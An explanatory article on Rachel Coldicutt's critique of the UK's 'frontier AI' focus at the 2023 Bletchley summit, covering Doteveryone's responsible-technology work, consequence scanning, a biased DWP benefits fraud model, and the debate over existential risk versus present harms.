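# Rachel Coldicutt's critique of "frontier AI" in UK policy

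## Who Rachel Coldicutt is and what she means by responsible technology

Rachel Coldicutt is a British technology researcher who criticised the UK government's approach to artificial intelligence in 2023. That year ministers focused their AI policy on "frontier AI" and the extreme risks it might bring. They used the term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. They brought the same focus to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November. Coldicutt said this focus left out most of what matters about AI, beginning with the harm that systems already in use do to people.

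General-purpose AI is AI that people can use for many purposes, including ones its developers did not intend. A chatbot that drafts letters and writes code is general-purpose, unlike a camera system that only reads number plates. Existential risk, in this debate, is the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Coldicutt had developed many of the ideas behind her objection by the end of 2019 at the think tank Doteveryone, largely through work on websites, apps and public services.

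### From reference books to Doteveryone

She began her career in reference publishing, working at Oxford University Press, on Microsoft's Encarta and at Encyclopædia Britannica, while publishers were moving from print to CD-ROM and the web. She told New Constellations that when she started working on the web in the nineties, it "wasn't really a job". She worked on the BBC's website in the early 2000s and became head of digital media at the Royal Opera House in 2008. In 2015 she took over as chief executive of Doteveryone, which the internet entrepreneur Martha Lane Fox had founded.

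In *Better than ethics*, a talk she gave in Bradford on 27 November 2019, Coldicutt told the audience that it was her last-but-one day at Doteveryone after four years, though some biographical accounts say she left in 2020. She went on to run Careful Industries, a research consultancy, and a UK Parliament committee later introduced her as its director of research and as Doteveryone's "founding CEO". She later worked on community tech and launched the Society for Hopeful Technologists in 2025.

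Coldicutt came to policy after making products for the public, and she draws a lesson from those years about what organisations measure. Her talk *Just enough Internet* (2019), which Doteveryone published, describes a spreadsheet that went round the BBC every Friday, ranking parts of the website by page views. A colleague worked out that webcams that refreshed every five seconds would raise the count automatically, and put them on as many pages as possible. One, supposedly in a haunted house, mostly showed a black square. The BBC recommissioned it for several years because the numbers kept rising. They would have risen somewhat anyway, because the share of people in the UK who were online went from 27% to 65% between 2000 and 2003.

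Her later reaction to a policy that singled out AI systems by how capable they were seems to reflect the same suspicion. The dictionaries may also be relevant, since much of the 2023 dispute was over a term, but this is a guess, whereas the webcam story is her own account.

### What Doteveryone asked and what it proposed

Doteveryone wanted what it called "responsible technology". In a recruitment notice on the jobs site CharityJob, it defined this as technology that promotes "a fair, inclusive and thriving democratic society", serves each person as well as the wider public, protects people from harm, and rests on a "fair and transparent value exchange". The last phrase presumably refers to people giving data or attention in return for a service. The definition applies to technology at any level of sophistication, so a badly designed benefits form can fail to meet it as easily as a chatbot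 can.

Much of the early work went into finding out what the public thought of that bargain. For its *2018 Digital Attitudes Report*, Doteveryone surveyed 2,000 people online and 500 by phone. Half said the internet had made life a lot better for people like them, but only 12% saw a very positive effect on society. Most respondents rejected each of the four trade-offs they were asked to judge. In the one closest to public services, a council moves everything online and cuts council tax, but some residents then struggle to reach it. 56% found this unacceptable and 36% acceptable. These answers need careful reading, because the question made the loss more obvious than it is in daily life, and 43% of the same sample said that trust hardly mattered because they needed the services anyway. Doteveryone repeated the survey in 2020, after Coldicutt had left, and Computer Weekly reported that 67%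 felt people like them had no say in what technology companies do.

*People, Power and Technology* (Miller and Coldicutt, 2019) reports a survey of 1,010 people in UK digital, data and technology jobs, which the polling company Ipsos MORI conducted online between 25 February and 6 March 2019. The main question was whether they had experienced someone at work making a decision about a technology that the respondents felt could have negative consequences for people or society. Overall, 28% said yes, compared with 59% of those working in AI.

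Ipsos MORI then asked the 287 people who had said yes what they had done about it. About half raised the matter with colleagues (51%) or with a manager or HR (47%), 10% did nothing, and 18% left the company. Among those in AI, 27% left. Miller and Coldicutt calculated from this that one in six of all AI workers had quit over such a decision, compared with one in twenty tech workers generally. On remedies, 45% thought the sector had too little regulation, and only 2% picked a voluntary "hippocratic oath" as the most effective safeguard. Most wanted more opportunity to assess the effects of their products (63%) and practical methods for doing so (78%).

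The survey is decent evidence that unease was common in the industry and more common in AI, but it is much weaker evidence about quitting. The 18% amounts to 53 people, and even if the 287 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 23%. The "one in six" figure for AI is based on at most those 53 people, and probably far fewer. The survey also can't establish that the decisions were harmful, because respondents judged that for themselves, and their examples ranged from addictive features to products sold without proper testing. Of those who reported a concern, 79% said it had been resolved satisfactorily, which doesn't fit well with the picture of an exodus. The body that asked whether workers wanted practical methods also made such methods, so it had an interest in the answer.

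In October 2018 Doteveryone set out its plans for government in *Introducing the Office for Responsible Technology*, after 48 interviews with regulators, lawyers, technologists and others. It had started with the idea of one regulator for the whole internet, but dropped it after concluding that every regulator was now dealing with digital technology in its own sector. The proposed Office would instead strengthen the skills and powers of existing regulators, gather evidence for the public and policymakers on technology's benefits and harms, and help people get redress, mediating when a company's own complaints process failed. Doteveryone estimated that the Office would cost about £37 million a year.

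Doteveryone was still asking for the Office in May 2020 (SCL, *Doteveryone report recommends creation of an Office for Responsible Technology*, 2020). The feature of the scheme that matters for the later argument is its focus on the places where people encounter technology, such as a bank or an election campaign, with little regard to how powerful the underlying system is.

### Consequence scanning

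Doteveryone's practical method was consequence scanning, a workshop in which a product team lists the likely effects of its product and decides what to do about each. Sam Brown created it there, according to Safety Tech Network's *Consequence Scanning*, and Doteveryone released it in early 2019. It suits "agile" teams, which build software in short cycles and already meet to plan each one.

In Digital Catapult's *Avoiding unintended consequences through an agile approach* (2019), Doteveryone recommended inviting more people to the session than such meetings usually have. It suggested the core team plus people from user research and design, security and risk, customer service, sales, and policy, partly because those who do not build the product every day can criticise it more freely. Doteveryone's *Consequence Scanning* page advises holding the session when a team first conceives a product,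 when it plans its roadmap, and when it creates features. Murray Design Playbook's *Consequence Scanning*, a guide with the same structure, allows 45 to 60 minutes.

Doteveryone's *Consequence Scanning Recommended Structure* sets out the steps of the exercise. The facilitator explains the focus and posts the intended consequences. Participants then work alone and in silence on the first question, which asks for the intended and unintended consequences of the product or feature. They post their answers, group similar ones, and take a second quiet period to add any ideas the other posts prompted. Next they sort the consequences into those the people in the room can act on, those they can influence through their networks, and those outside their control that they should still understand and monitor. They turn to the other two questions only after sorting, choosing which positive consequences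 to focus on and which consequences to mitigate. Everyone votes at the same time, using dots. The team then discusses what to change, makes named people responsible for it, and records the results in a log, from which they go into the backlog, the team's list of pending work.

Suppose a council is planning a chatbot to take repair requests from its housing tenants. Participants quickly post up the intended consequences: tenants can report a leak at midnight, and the phone queue gets shorter. In the quiet time, a call handler writes that tenants who ring about one problem often mention another, such as a baby sleeping in a damp room, which the bot won't ask about. A designer writes that people with little English or an old phone will give up halfway. The prompt sheet, Doteveryone's *Unintended Consequences of Digital Technology* (2020), has an entry for this, "Users not imagined", and another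 for "Lack of system monitoring and support". The second might prompt someone to notice that repair requests will fall when tenants give up, and that the fall will look like success on the council's dashboard.

The team then sorts the consequences by how much control it has over them. It can act on the abandoned chats by counting them, keeping the phone line open and passing any mention of damp or gas to a person. It can influence, but not decide, how fast the repairs contractor turns up or when the supplier changes the bot's underlying software. It can only monitor whether tenants across the borough come to trust the council less. The team then votes, probably choosing the shorter queue as the benefit to focus on and, with luck, the damp room as the harm to mitigate. Before the meeting ends, it makes someone responsible for the rule about damp.

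Teams have used the method on comparable services. The civic technology charity mySociety adopted it for tools that let residents report noise and antisocial behaviour, and explained in *What is consequence scanning?* that reports about people need more care than reports about things. The software company Salesforce tells trainees in *Incorporate Ethics by Design Concepts* that it uses the process too. The fullest account, *Consequence scanning* (2023), comes from the designers of GOV.UK Forms, the government's tool for making online forms. They ran a one-hour session on what would happen when they opened the tool to more users, with prompts including "Who will be accountable when something goes wrong?" The session produced a ranked set of risks and tickets for the work, but the designers found the method "not that useful with new and undefined ideas". That is a problem for Doteveryone's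 advice to start at the very beginning, before people grow attached to their plans, because a team may have too little to scan at that stage.

The larger weakness is that the exercise is voluntary. A company can skip the session, or hold it and ignore the log, without any outsider knowing. A team may also fail to foresee harm to people who are absent, and the voting makes this worse because a harm to a small group with nobody in the room will get few dots. NCVO's *Consequence scanning when you work with technology*, written for voluntary organisations, says the exercise has the most impact when it includes the community the organisation wants to help. In the repairs example, that would mean tenants, especially those who don't answer council surveys. There is also little evidence of how much difference the method makes. Doteveryone's *Consequence Scanning Making Waves*, published a few months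 after the release, offered appreciative comments from users, but these don't show what the teams would have built otherwise.

### "Just enough Internet"

Consequence scanning assumes that a team will build something. In October 2019, at a conference on public service internet held by BBC Research & Development and the PublicSpaces group, Coldicutt asked whether public bodies should build so much. In her talk, *Just enough Internet*, she argued that YouTube and Netflix exist to deliver value to shareholders, which she did not object to in itself, while the NHS, the BBC and the benefits system exist to meet everyone's needs with limited money. She said these public services had nonetheless borrowed the companies' habits. She quoted a founder of the Government Digital Service, the unit that set the pattern for UK online services, on wanting to build it "the way Google built Google". She acknowledged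 that he meant the technical methods, but she still thought taxpayer-funded services should be "data light", should not feel magical, and should sometimes be compassionate.

She wanted public services to collect only the data they need at the time, to stop automating by default, and to stop competing with platforms over problems that others can solve. Her example of such competition was the BBC's podcast app. She argued that before adding even one field to a form, a service should be sure that the benefit justifies the environmental harm and that the change will serve all of the public. Her environmental argument relies on a forecast that only 16% of the world's data would be structured enough to be useful by 2020. She concluded that the other 84% was sitting unused on servers. That inference is loose, but her complaint about hoarding data does not depend on the exact figure.

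Coldicutt does not reject technology. She called the policy "Sufficient Technology: just enough to make it work better for the people that count". She also endorsed a recommendation by Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, that governments use technology to raise the living standards of people on welfare instead of obsessing about fraud and savings. A month later, in *Better than ethics*, she called for a moderate path between technological determinism and luddism, with "just enough automation".

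But a public body that holds back while businesses press on may fall behind them. If the BBC leaves podcast apps to others, people will hear its programmes in another company's app, on that company's terms. If a council turns down automation that works, its tenants will wait longer on the phone, and the people Coldicutt wants to protect will probably suffer most.

Coldicutt said that UK public bodies outside the military will probably never have the staff, money or computing power to match the big companies, so trying would likely produce poor imitations, which hurt people. She cited the Metropolitan Police's Gangs Violence Matrix, a database that Amnesty International had found was based on assumptions about young black men. Jobcentres, schools and housing associations could see it, and boys as young as 12 came under suspicion. This led to expulsions and evictions. She thought it better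 for public services to set their own standards, which businesses might eventually catch up with.

This is a convincing argument against building a state-run Netflix. It is less useful to a council that can buy a good system ready-made, because the council doesn't need to match the supplier's resources. It needs enough skill to check what it is buying and to turn it down, and "just enough" doesn't specify how much skill that is. The idea has lasted nonetheless, and her newsletter, also called *Just enough Internet*, was still running under that name in June 2026, when she was writing about large language models and "the coming formification of everything".

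### Why she distrusts "ethics"

By the time she left Doteveryone, its crowdsourced list of ethical codes, principles and guidelines for technology had reached 27 pages. She said in *Better than ethics* that none of them had really caught on or changed the world. She suspected that companies in particular wrote such codes as "a way of defining the bottom of the barrel", an agreement on the least they could credibly do. She saw the same fault in "Do no harm", because people would know what to avoid but not what to aim for. She also thought the codes were reinventing the broad agreement on what is good for people that already existed outside the technology industry, in human rights law and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

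Coldicutt called this a "suspicion" and did not name a company that had used a code in this way. Human rights law also doesn't specify how a housing team should weigh a faster repair against a more intrusive question, so someone still has to write practical guidance, as Doteveryone had. But the talk does expose a gap in Doteveryone's method. In consequence scanning, a team checks whether a product fits the organisation's values, so a firm that values growth above everything could run the workshop faithfully and be satisfied with the result. Rights and development goals are set outside the firm, so it cannot adjust them to suit its product.

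She was equally critical of some of her own work. In 2018 Doteveryone had measured how well people understood digital technology and called for better public understanding. Among other things, it found that 62% did not realise their social networks could affect the news they saw. Coldicutt now thought this work might have "slightly missed the point", because nobody could understand the whole of the digital world, and a legal right to have an automated decision explained does not give people time to follow the explanation. She called pushing the duty of understanding back onto individuals "an act of confusion and disempowerment", and wanted the people who make and commission technology to take on more of that duty.

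## What "frontier AI" meant at the Bletchley summit and why she objected

In June 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced a global summit on AI safety. His government chose to focus it mainly on the most capable AI systems. Before the summit opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November, Coldicutt objected to that choice and to how the government had made it.

### The definition and the grid

A week before the summit, the UK government published a discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, that defined the term as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. In 2023, these were mostly large language models, which learn to produce text by predicting the next word. *Frontier AI* named the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. The definition left out powerful but narrower systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins.

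The models that count as frontier AI change as the technology improves. A model that qualified in 2023 stopped qualifying once better models overtook it, although it had not become any safer.

*AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's guidance for the Bletchley summit, presented the event's scope as a grid. One axis separated narrow AI, which does a single task or a small set of tasks, from general AI. The other showed potential harm.

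| | Narrow AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| **More potential harm** | Narrow AI with dangerous capabilities: in scope | Frontier AI: in scope |
| **Less potential harm** | Low-risk narrow AI: out of scope | Foundation models below the frontier: out of scope |

Developers train a foundation model on broad data so that people can adapt it to many tasks. The two boxes on the general side of the grid differ only in how advanced the model is, so harm and capability amount to the same thing there. Officials included a few systems on the narrow side because they could not tell how narrow or general the riskiest future systems would be.

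Within this scope they concentrated on misuse, such as a criminal getting help with a biological or cyber attack, and on loss of control over advanced systems. They accepted that AI could also discriminate, mislead people and automate jobs on a large scale, but thought existing international efforts and national policymaking could deal with these problems better. They pointed to work at the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the Hiroshima AI Process. Sunak's own reason, Computer Weekly reported, was that existential risk was nothing to lose sleep over yet but would have "incredibly serious" consequences if it came about.

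### A benefits model on the grid

One system that the grid leaves out is run by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). People who claim Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to cover their bills before the first payment arrives. DWP's public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes a classifier that estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. Staff review the high-risk requests and decide whether to pay. The department began using machine learning for this in 2021-22, according to UKAuthority.

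The Public Law Project, a legal charity, used freedom of information law to obtain an internal analysis from February 2024. Officials had found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. They had redacted the details showing which age groups and nationalities fared worse.

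In July 2025, DWP released figures for the year to March 2025 in a fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). Each figure below is a ratio, so 2.80 means 2.8 times as likely as the comparison group. A referral counts as correct if staff then refused the advance.

| Group | Compared with | Chance of referral | Chance that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
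| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The result for people aged 55 to 65 is the most worrying of these, since the model flagged them far more often and was wrong about them more often. The nationality result is harder to judge. Referrals were about as reliable for foreign claimants as for British ones, which is one common standard of fairness, but foreign claimants were still more than twice as likely to be checked and pass.

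In its defence, the department said that the model was about three times better than random selection at finding fraud, that staff did not know which cases it had referred, and that people who passed the check typically waited one extra day. It saw "minimal concerns" of discrimination and kept the model running, but promised to retrain it. It could not test for race or sex because too few claimants had answered the equality questions. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that Amnesty International told MPs the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". The IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in the UK, accepted in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that nationality is not a risk factor in the model, and closed the matter. But a model can still flag foreigners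 more often through other facts about their claims, so leaving out nationality does not explain the disparity away.

The tool does one job, so it belongs on the narrow side of the grid. It can't help anyone make a weapon or break into a network, so it has no dangerous capability in the government's sense. It therefore goes in the box for low-risk narrow AI, which was outside the summit's scope.

Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* reports that the system profiled about one million people in a year, which makes "low-risk" an odd label for it. The grid works for a single catastrophic event but works badly for small harms spread over many people, some of whom can't pay a bill while they wait. Still, a meeting of ministers and AI companies would have been a poor place to fix an age disparity in a British benefits model. The government had said that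 domestic processes would handle bias, and here they eventually did something, though the problem became public only through a charity's information request. The week before the summit, Sunak was promoting AI as a way to "clamp down" on benefit fraud, according to Amnesty International UK's *Sunak's AI Summit should consider possible discriminatory impact of the technology*.

### Safety as a question of power

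Coldicutt had seen a version of the grid by 7 October 2023, when she published *AI Safety is a Social Problem* in her newsletter. She wrote that AI safety is "primarily, an issue of power and influence". She thought people kept presenting it as a technical puzzle because those who care most about technology tend to be technologists. As an example, she cited a column in that day's Financial Times in which John Thornhill regretted the lack of a "political Alan Turing" who could crack the code of safety. She answered that safety was a matter for the whole of society, not for "a lone male hero".

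Part of the problem is technical, though. Researchers have to test a model to find out whether it could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and sharing power more fairly would not give them the answer. Her argument is much stronger about what happens after the tests, because somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, who bears it and whether the company may release the model anyway. The government's own definition of AI safety was broad enough to cover all of this. In the guidance, officials defined it as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, including psychological and economic harms to individuals, but then left most of those harms for others to discuss.

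She also argued that if the UK got the global approach to governance it wanted, whoever set the rules would gain global power, including the power to set new norms outside "existing social contracts". This would be true of any international rules, so it matters who writes them. But it is a weak argument against having them, since companies sell these models across borders. The summit produced no binding rules. The countries present signed the Bletchley Declaration, agreeing to identify shared risks and to build their own "respective risk-based policies" (quoted in Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest*, 2023).

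### "Dangerous capabilities"

Coldicutt found the published scope both vague and extremely specific, a combination she said often means "someone's not entirely sure what they're talking about". She added that, as far as she knew, "dangerous capabilities" and "cutting-edge LLMs" were not yet technical terms.

Coldicutt was wrong about "dangerous capabilities". *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by researchers from organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft, defined frontier AI as foundation models whose dangerous capabilities could "pose severe risks to public safety". Its examples, which the law firm Bristows lists, included enabling non-experts to design new biochemical weapons and mounting mass disinformation campaigns with little effort. Developers and government institutes now routinely test new models for such capabilities.

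Her complaint about vagueness was fairer. The July definition is based on how dangerous a model could be, while the government's is based on how capable it is. Weeks before the summit, it was still unclear whether ChatGPT counted as frontier AI and would be covered. Gradient Institute (2023), an Australian research body, said that neither the free nor the paid version ran on a frontier model, though an early GPT-4 that OpenAI kept in-house would qualify. The government's discussion paper, however, listed the models behind ChatGPT as its first example. The AI minister also gave ChatGPT as an example of what the summit was for, according to City A.M.'s *'Doom mongering' Bletchley Declaration slammed by tech experts for lack of scope*.

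The July paper also supports her argument about power. Bristows traces much of the summit's focus to it, and several of its authors worked for companies that built frontier models. Few people outside those companies knew the models as well in 2023, so the companies' involvement doesn't make the definition a bad one, but it does mean they had helped to define the problem before ministers invited anyone to discuss it.

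### The guest list, the forum and the open letter

Coldicutt noted that the government had announced the summit with quotations from five companies and "not a single voice" from universities or civil society (charities, campaigns, unions and community groups outside the state and the market). Her count is right. *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, the UK government's announcement of 7 June, quotes only Sunak and people from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Palantir, Microsoft UK and Faculty, a British AI firm. In his quotation, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind stressed that it was important to bring in academia and civil society.

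The government then widened its invitations. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, held a roundtable with civil society groups, and officials arranged four events with partners such as the Royal Society and the British Academy. Officials had planned for about 100 guests at Bletchley, to keep the discussion focused, and about 150 came, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023). The Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and other civil society groups signed a joint statement, CDT's *Civil Society Communique* (2023). They complained that only "a small subset" of groups like theirs had been invited, and too few people from outside the richer countries.

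Coldicutt had also doubted that the summit would be open to challenge, but on the second day Amba Kak, who ran the AI Now Institute, made a point there close to Coldicutt's own. Kak warned government leaders and AI executives that they risked entrenching the power of "a handful of private actors" over the economy and social institutions. She published the speech as *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak* (2023).

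Coldicutt responded to the guest list by holding her own event. Her social enterprise, Promising Trouble, produced the AI and Society Forum at the Wellcome Collection in London on 31 October, the day before the summit opened. It offered 154 free tickets to campaigners, activists and "experts by experience", especially people without a big institution behind them, and left most of the programme to attendees. Two weeks later, in *Let's Make AI Work for 8 Billion People Not 8 Billionaires* (2023), she reported that 150 people had attended, almost exactly as many as went to Bletchley. Forty contributors had run 18 sessions on subjects such as bias, automation in schools, labour organising and the use of AI at borders. Ed Husic, the Australian industry and science minister, had joined a side conversation in the afternoon.

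One aim of the day was to write an alternative agenda for the summit, but it was far too late to change the official one. In her report, she is enthusiastic about the energy in the room and mentions no commitment from the UK government. She and her colleagues were still working out what to do next. The forum probably did more to bring people together than to influence ministers, though she had not expected to change the summit's scope so late.

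A day before the forum, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit a "missed opportunity". Connected by Data, a campaign for community influence over data and AI, coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group. The signatories objected to a "closed door event" about remote risks while people were already losing jobs "by algorithm" and being unfairly profiled when they applied for loans. They asked for affected communities to be included as equals.

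It is unclear whether Coldicutt signed the letter, which is very close to her own position. The public lists of main signatories from the TUC and from Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, include neither her nor her organisations, but both lists are selective. Her documented connection to the letter is that all three groups that coordinated it were due to speak at her forum the next day.

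### What the narrow scope produced

The summit had two lasting results. Governments commissioned a review of the science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report. Sunak also turned his Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, a public body for testing advanced models. The government later renamed the institute. Ciaran Martin, a professor at Oxford, told critics that the realistic alternative to this summit was no summit at all.

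Coldicutt had predicted the institute. She thought the event would be more about geopolitics and attracting business than the detail of governance, and reported speculation that the goal was to make "Brexit Britain" the home of such a body. That may well have been part of the motive, but the institute could still be useful. She also wrote that an "extremely cynical person" might connect Sunak's interest in technology with his job prospects. He later became a senior adviser to Anthropic, but ACOBA, the committee that vetted former ministers' jobs, found no suggestion that he had acted in office in expectation of the role (*Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*).

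The discussions at Bletchley covered more than the grid did. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* lists "societal diffusion" as one of four risk categories that the guests discussed, and the Bletchley Declaration opened with the uses and harms of existing AI. But the new work that followed was mostly about frontier AI. Elena Simperl, a computer scientist at King's College London, told City A.M. that this emphasis overlooked powerful systems that had been in use for ten years and were "already doing real harms".

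A two-day meeting on everything from bioweapons to benefits would probably have agreed on less, so the narrow scope was reasonable for one event. It is harder to justify as the centre of a national AI policy, because a narrow focus makes sense there only if someone else works on the other issues with similar urgency. The UK set up no comparable institute for systems like the benefits model.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

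The second summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, kept safety on the agenda and added innovation and inclusion. Just before it opened, 25 leading AI scientists complained that governments had done too little about the risks since Bletchley, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024). They accepted the focus on extreme risk and wanted governments to act on it.

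The larger change came in Paris in February 2025, when France called its meeting the AI Action Summit. Backers of a new initiative, Current AI, planned to launch a fund there for "public goods" in AI. Fortune (2025) reported that supporters wanted public data sets and incentives to develop small models. These aims are nearly the opposite of a focus on the frontier and close to Coldicutt's "just enough". India then named its summit, held in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, the AI Impact Summit.

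The wider scope addressed much of her complaint, but the people most worried about extreme risks now felt excluded. Before the New Delhi meeting, campaigners said in a petition, *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again*, that economic interests had "sidelined" safety in Paris. PauseAI's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* urged the public to press their leaders on the same point.

The later summits did much less to meet her objection about power. Fortune's report on the call for public goods led with the technology executives and venture capitalists who had signed it, among them Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. Prominent people from the industry were again helping to set the agenda before the leaders met, which she had objected to in October 2023. Their proposals may still have been good, and some would suit the community groups Coldicutt works with.

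## Her argument that present harms should come before existential risk

After the Bletchley summit, Coldicutt explained the priorities behind her objections in two short pieces. Both put present harms, such as biased decisions, surveillance and abusive fake images, ahead of existential risk. She posted *Is it possible for general purpose AI to do no harm?* in her newsletter on 29 January 2024 to write up what she had wanted to tell the Young Pugwash Conference, whose theme was AI, peace and security. *AI Safety Is a Narrative Problem* (2024) followed in the Harvard Data Science Review a few months later.

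She leaves open whether AI will create existential risks. At the end of the January piece, she wrote that her concern was not the "existential risks that AI may or may not create" but "how the tools we already have could be weaponised without restraint".

In the narrative essay, Coldicutt criticised talk about p(doom), an informal term for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. She called this talk "myth-making and rhetorical bluster", in paragraphs that jmason (2026) reposted under the essay's title, and thought it concealed "a bid for power". Someone could agree with all of that and still put the risk at 10%. It is hard to rank present harms against existential risk without some view of how likely the catastrophe is, and she doesn't give one in her remarks about rhetoric.

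### The argument about attention

Across the two pieces, Coldicutt argues that dramatic, simple stories get the most attention, which gives technology leaders influence. Because attention is limited, present harms get less of it. Those harms are real and fall on people with little power, so she concludes that policy should put them first.

Coldicutt thought journalists found p(doom) compelling because they knew the plot from Greek myths and superhero stories, while most technology news is "boring as hell". Ryan Heath, then a journalist at Axios, partly agreed, saying in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that he was not surprised negative scenarios got more clicks. But a biased welfare algorithm is also bad news, so p(doom) stories presumably attract attention more because they are dramatic than because they are negative.

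Warnings about extinction may attract headlines, but Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) concluded that these warnings had not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rose when messages dealt with nearer problems such as jobs, relationships and mental health.

Coldicutt mostly uses satire to explain how attention becomes influence. She compared Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, to a cartoon villain who makes outlandish claims before failing to take over the "Tri-State Area". In her parody, Altman begs governments to regulate what his technology might become and hopes they will skip over "current copyright abuses and potentially lethal misinformation". She also described a Cambridge Q&A with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google. He spoke easily about the technology but admitted knowing little about politics or regulation. The audience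 laughed, but she did not find it funny.

Company researchers helped define frontier AI, which is better evidence than the cartoon. De et al. (2026), who study how companies talk about safety, also warn that it can become a "strategic discourse" for those with the resources to steer the public and regulators.

The suspicion was still common in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote publicly about the risk of extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took his post for a gaffe or for "fear marketing", as it came weeks before a stock market listing that could value the company at $2 trillion. His view was not new. Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance of things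 going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Commercial motives can't easily explain Hinton's estimate, and they wouldn't make the other estimates wrong.

Campaigners also use warnings of extinction against the companies. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) reported that 112 UK lawmakers had backed a campaign on extinction risks and binding regulation by his group, ControlAI. Companies trying to gain power by talking about doom would be unlikely to want that result.

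Coldicutt is probably right that grand stories give technology leaders influence, but she tied this too closely to predictions of doom, because a promise of growth can have the same effect. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that by 2025–2026 the opportunities of AI, rather than its risks, were driving many political decisions. He is hardly neutral, but Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By*, also count "accelerationists", who want to unleash AI, among the groups whose stories shape policy.

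### Whether extinction stories crowd out present harms

The claim about distraction is the easiest part of her argument to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. One group read five headlines, with opening text, about existential risk. Another read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the style would be the same across groups.

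Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely it was to happen within ten years, or how significant the impact would be. The June experiment covered all three. The table shows how the existential headlines affected ratings of immediate risks.

| Experiment | Participants | Rating of immediate risks | Effect | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
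| May 2024 | 1,500 in the UK, 1,500 in the US | Impact, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Just missed |
| May 2024 | The same | Likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| June 2024 | The same | Impact, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |
| June 2024 | The same | Likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |

The headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June, but they did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. Only the 0.42-point drop in May suggests distraction. It narrowly missed significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing 69 hypotheses, and it did not recur in June. In every group in the June experiment, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

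*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took the study to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

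Her wording fits the evidence better. The experiments measured public concern, not ministers' attention or budgets. A survey respondent can rate every worry ten out of ten, but ministers and officials have limited time, and an official testing whether a chatbot helps with bioweapons can't spend those hours on a benefits model. Five headlines are also little exposure compared with the coverage in 2023.

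The evidence on governments and companies is thinner, but it leans Coldicutt's way. A 2023 article in Science, excerpted in the Social Science Research Council's *AI safety on whose terms?*, noted that the UK had put £100 million into its new taskforce on foundation models. Major AI companies were meanwhile reportedly investing in AI safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from current systems. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the investment caused the cuts, or that the £100 million would otherwise have gone to welfare or policing. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords called fears about human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though a committee did not rule out catastrophe.

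### Which should come first

Few people in this dispute deny that present harms are real, but a harm can be real and unfair without being the most important one to prevent. In the January piece, Coldicutt explained that present harms are hard to spot because they can be diffuse and tend to reach people "under-represented in power" first. Her example was facial recognition, and she pointed to Amnesty International's investigation in New York and to *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's study of bias in the technology. The welfare-fraud model fits her description too.

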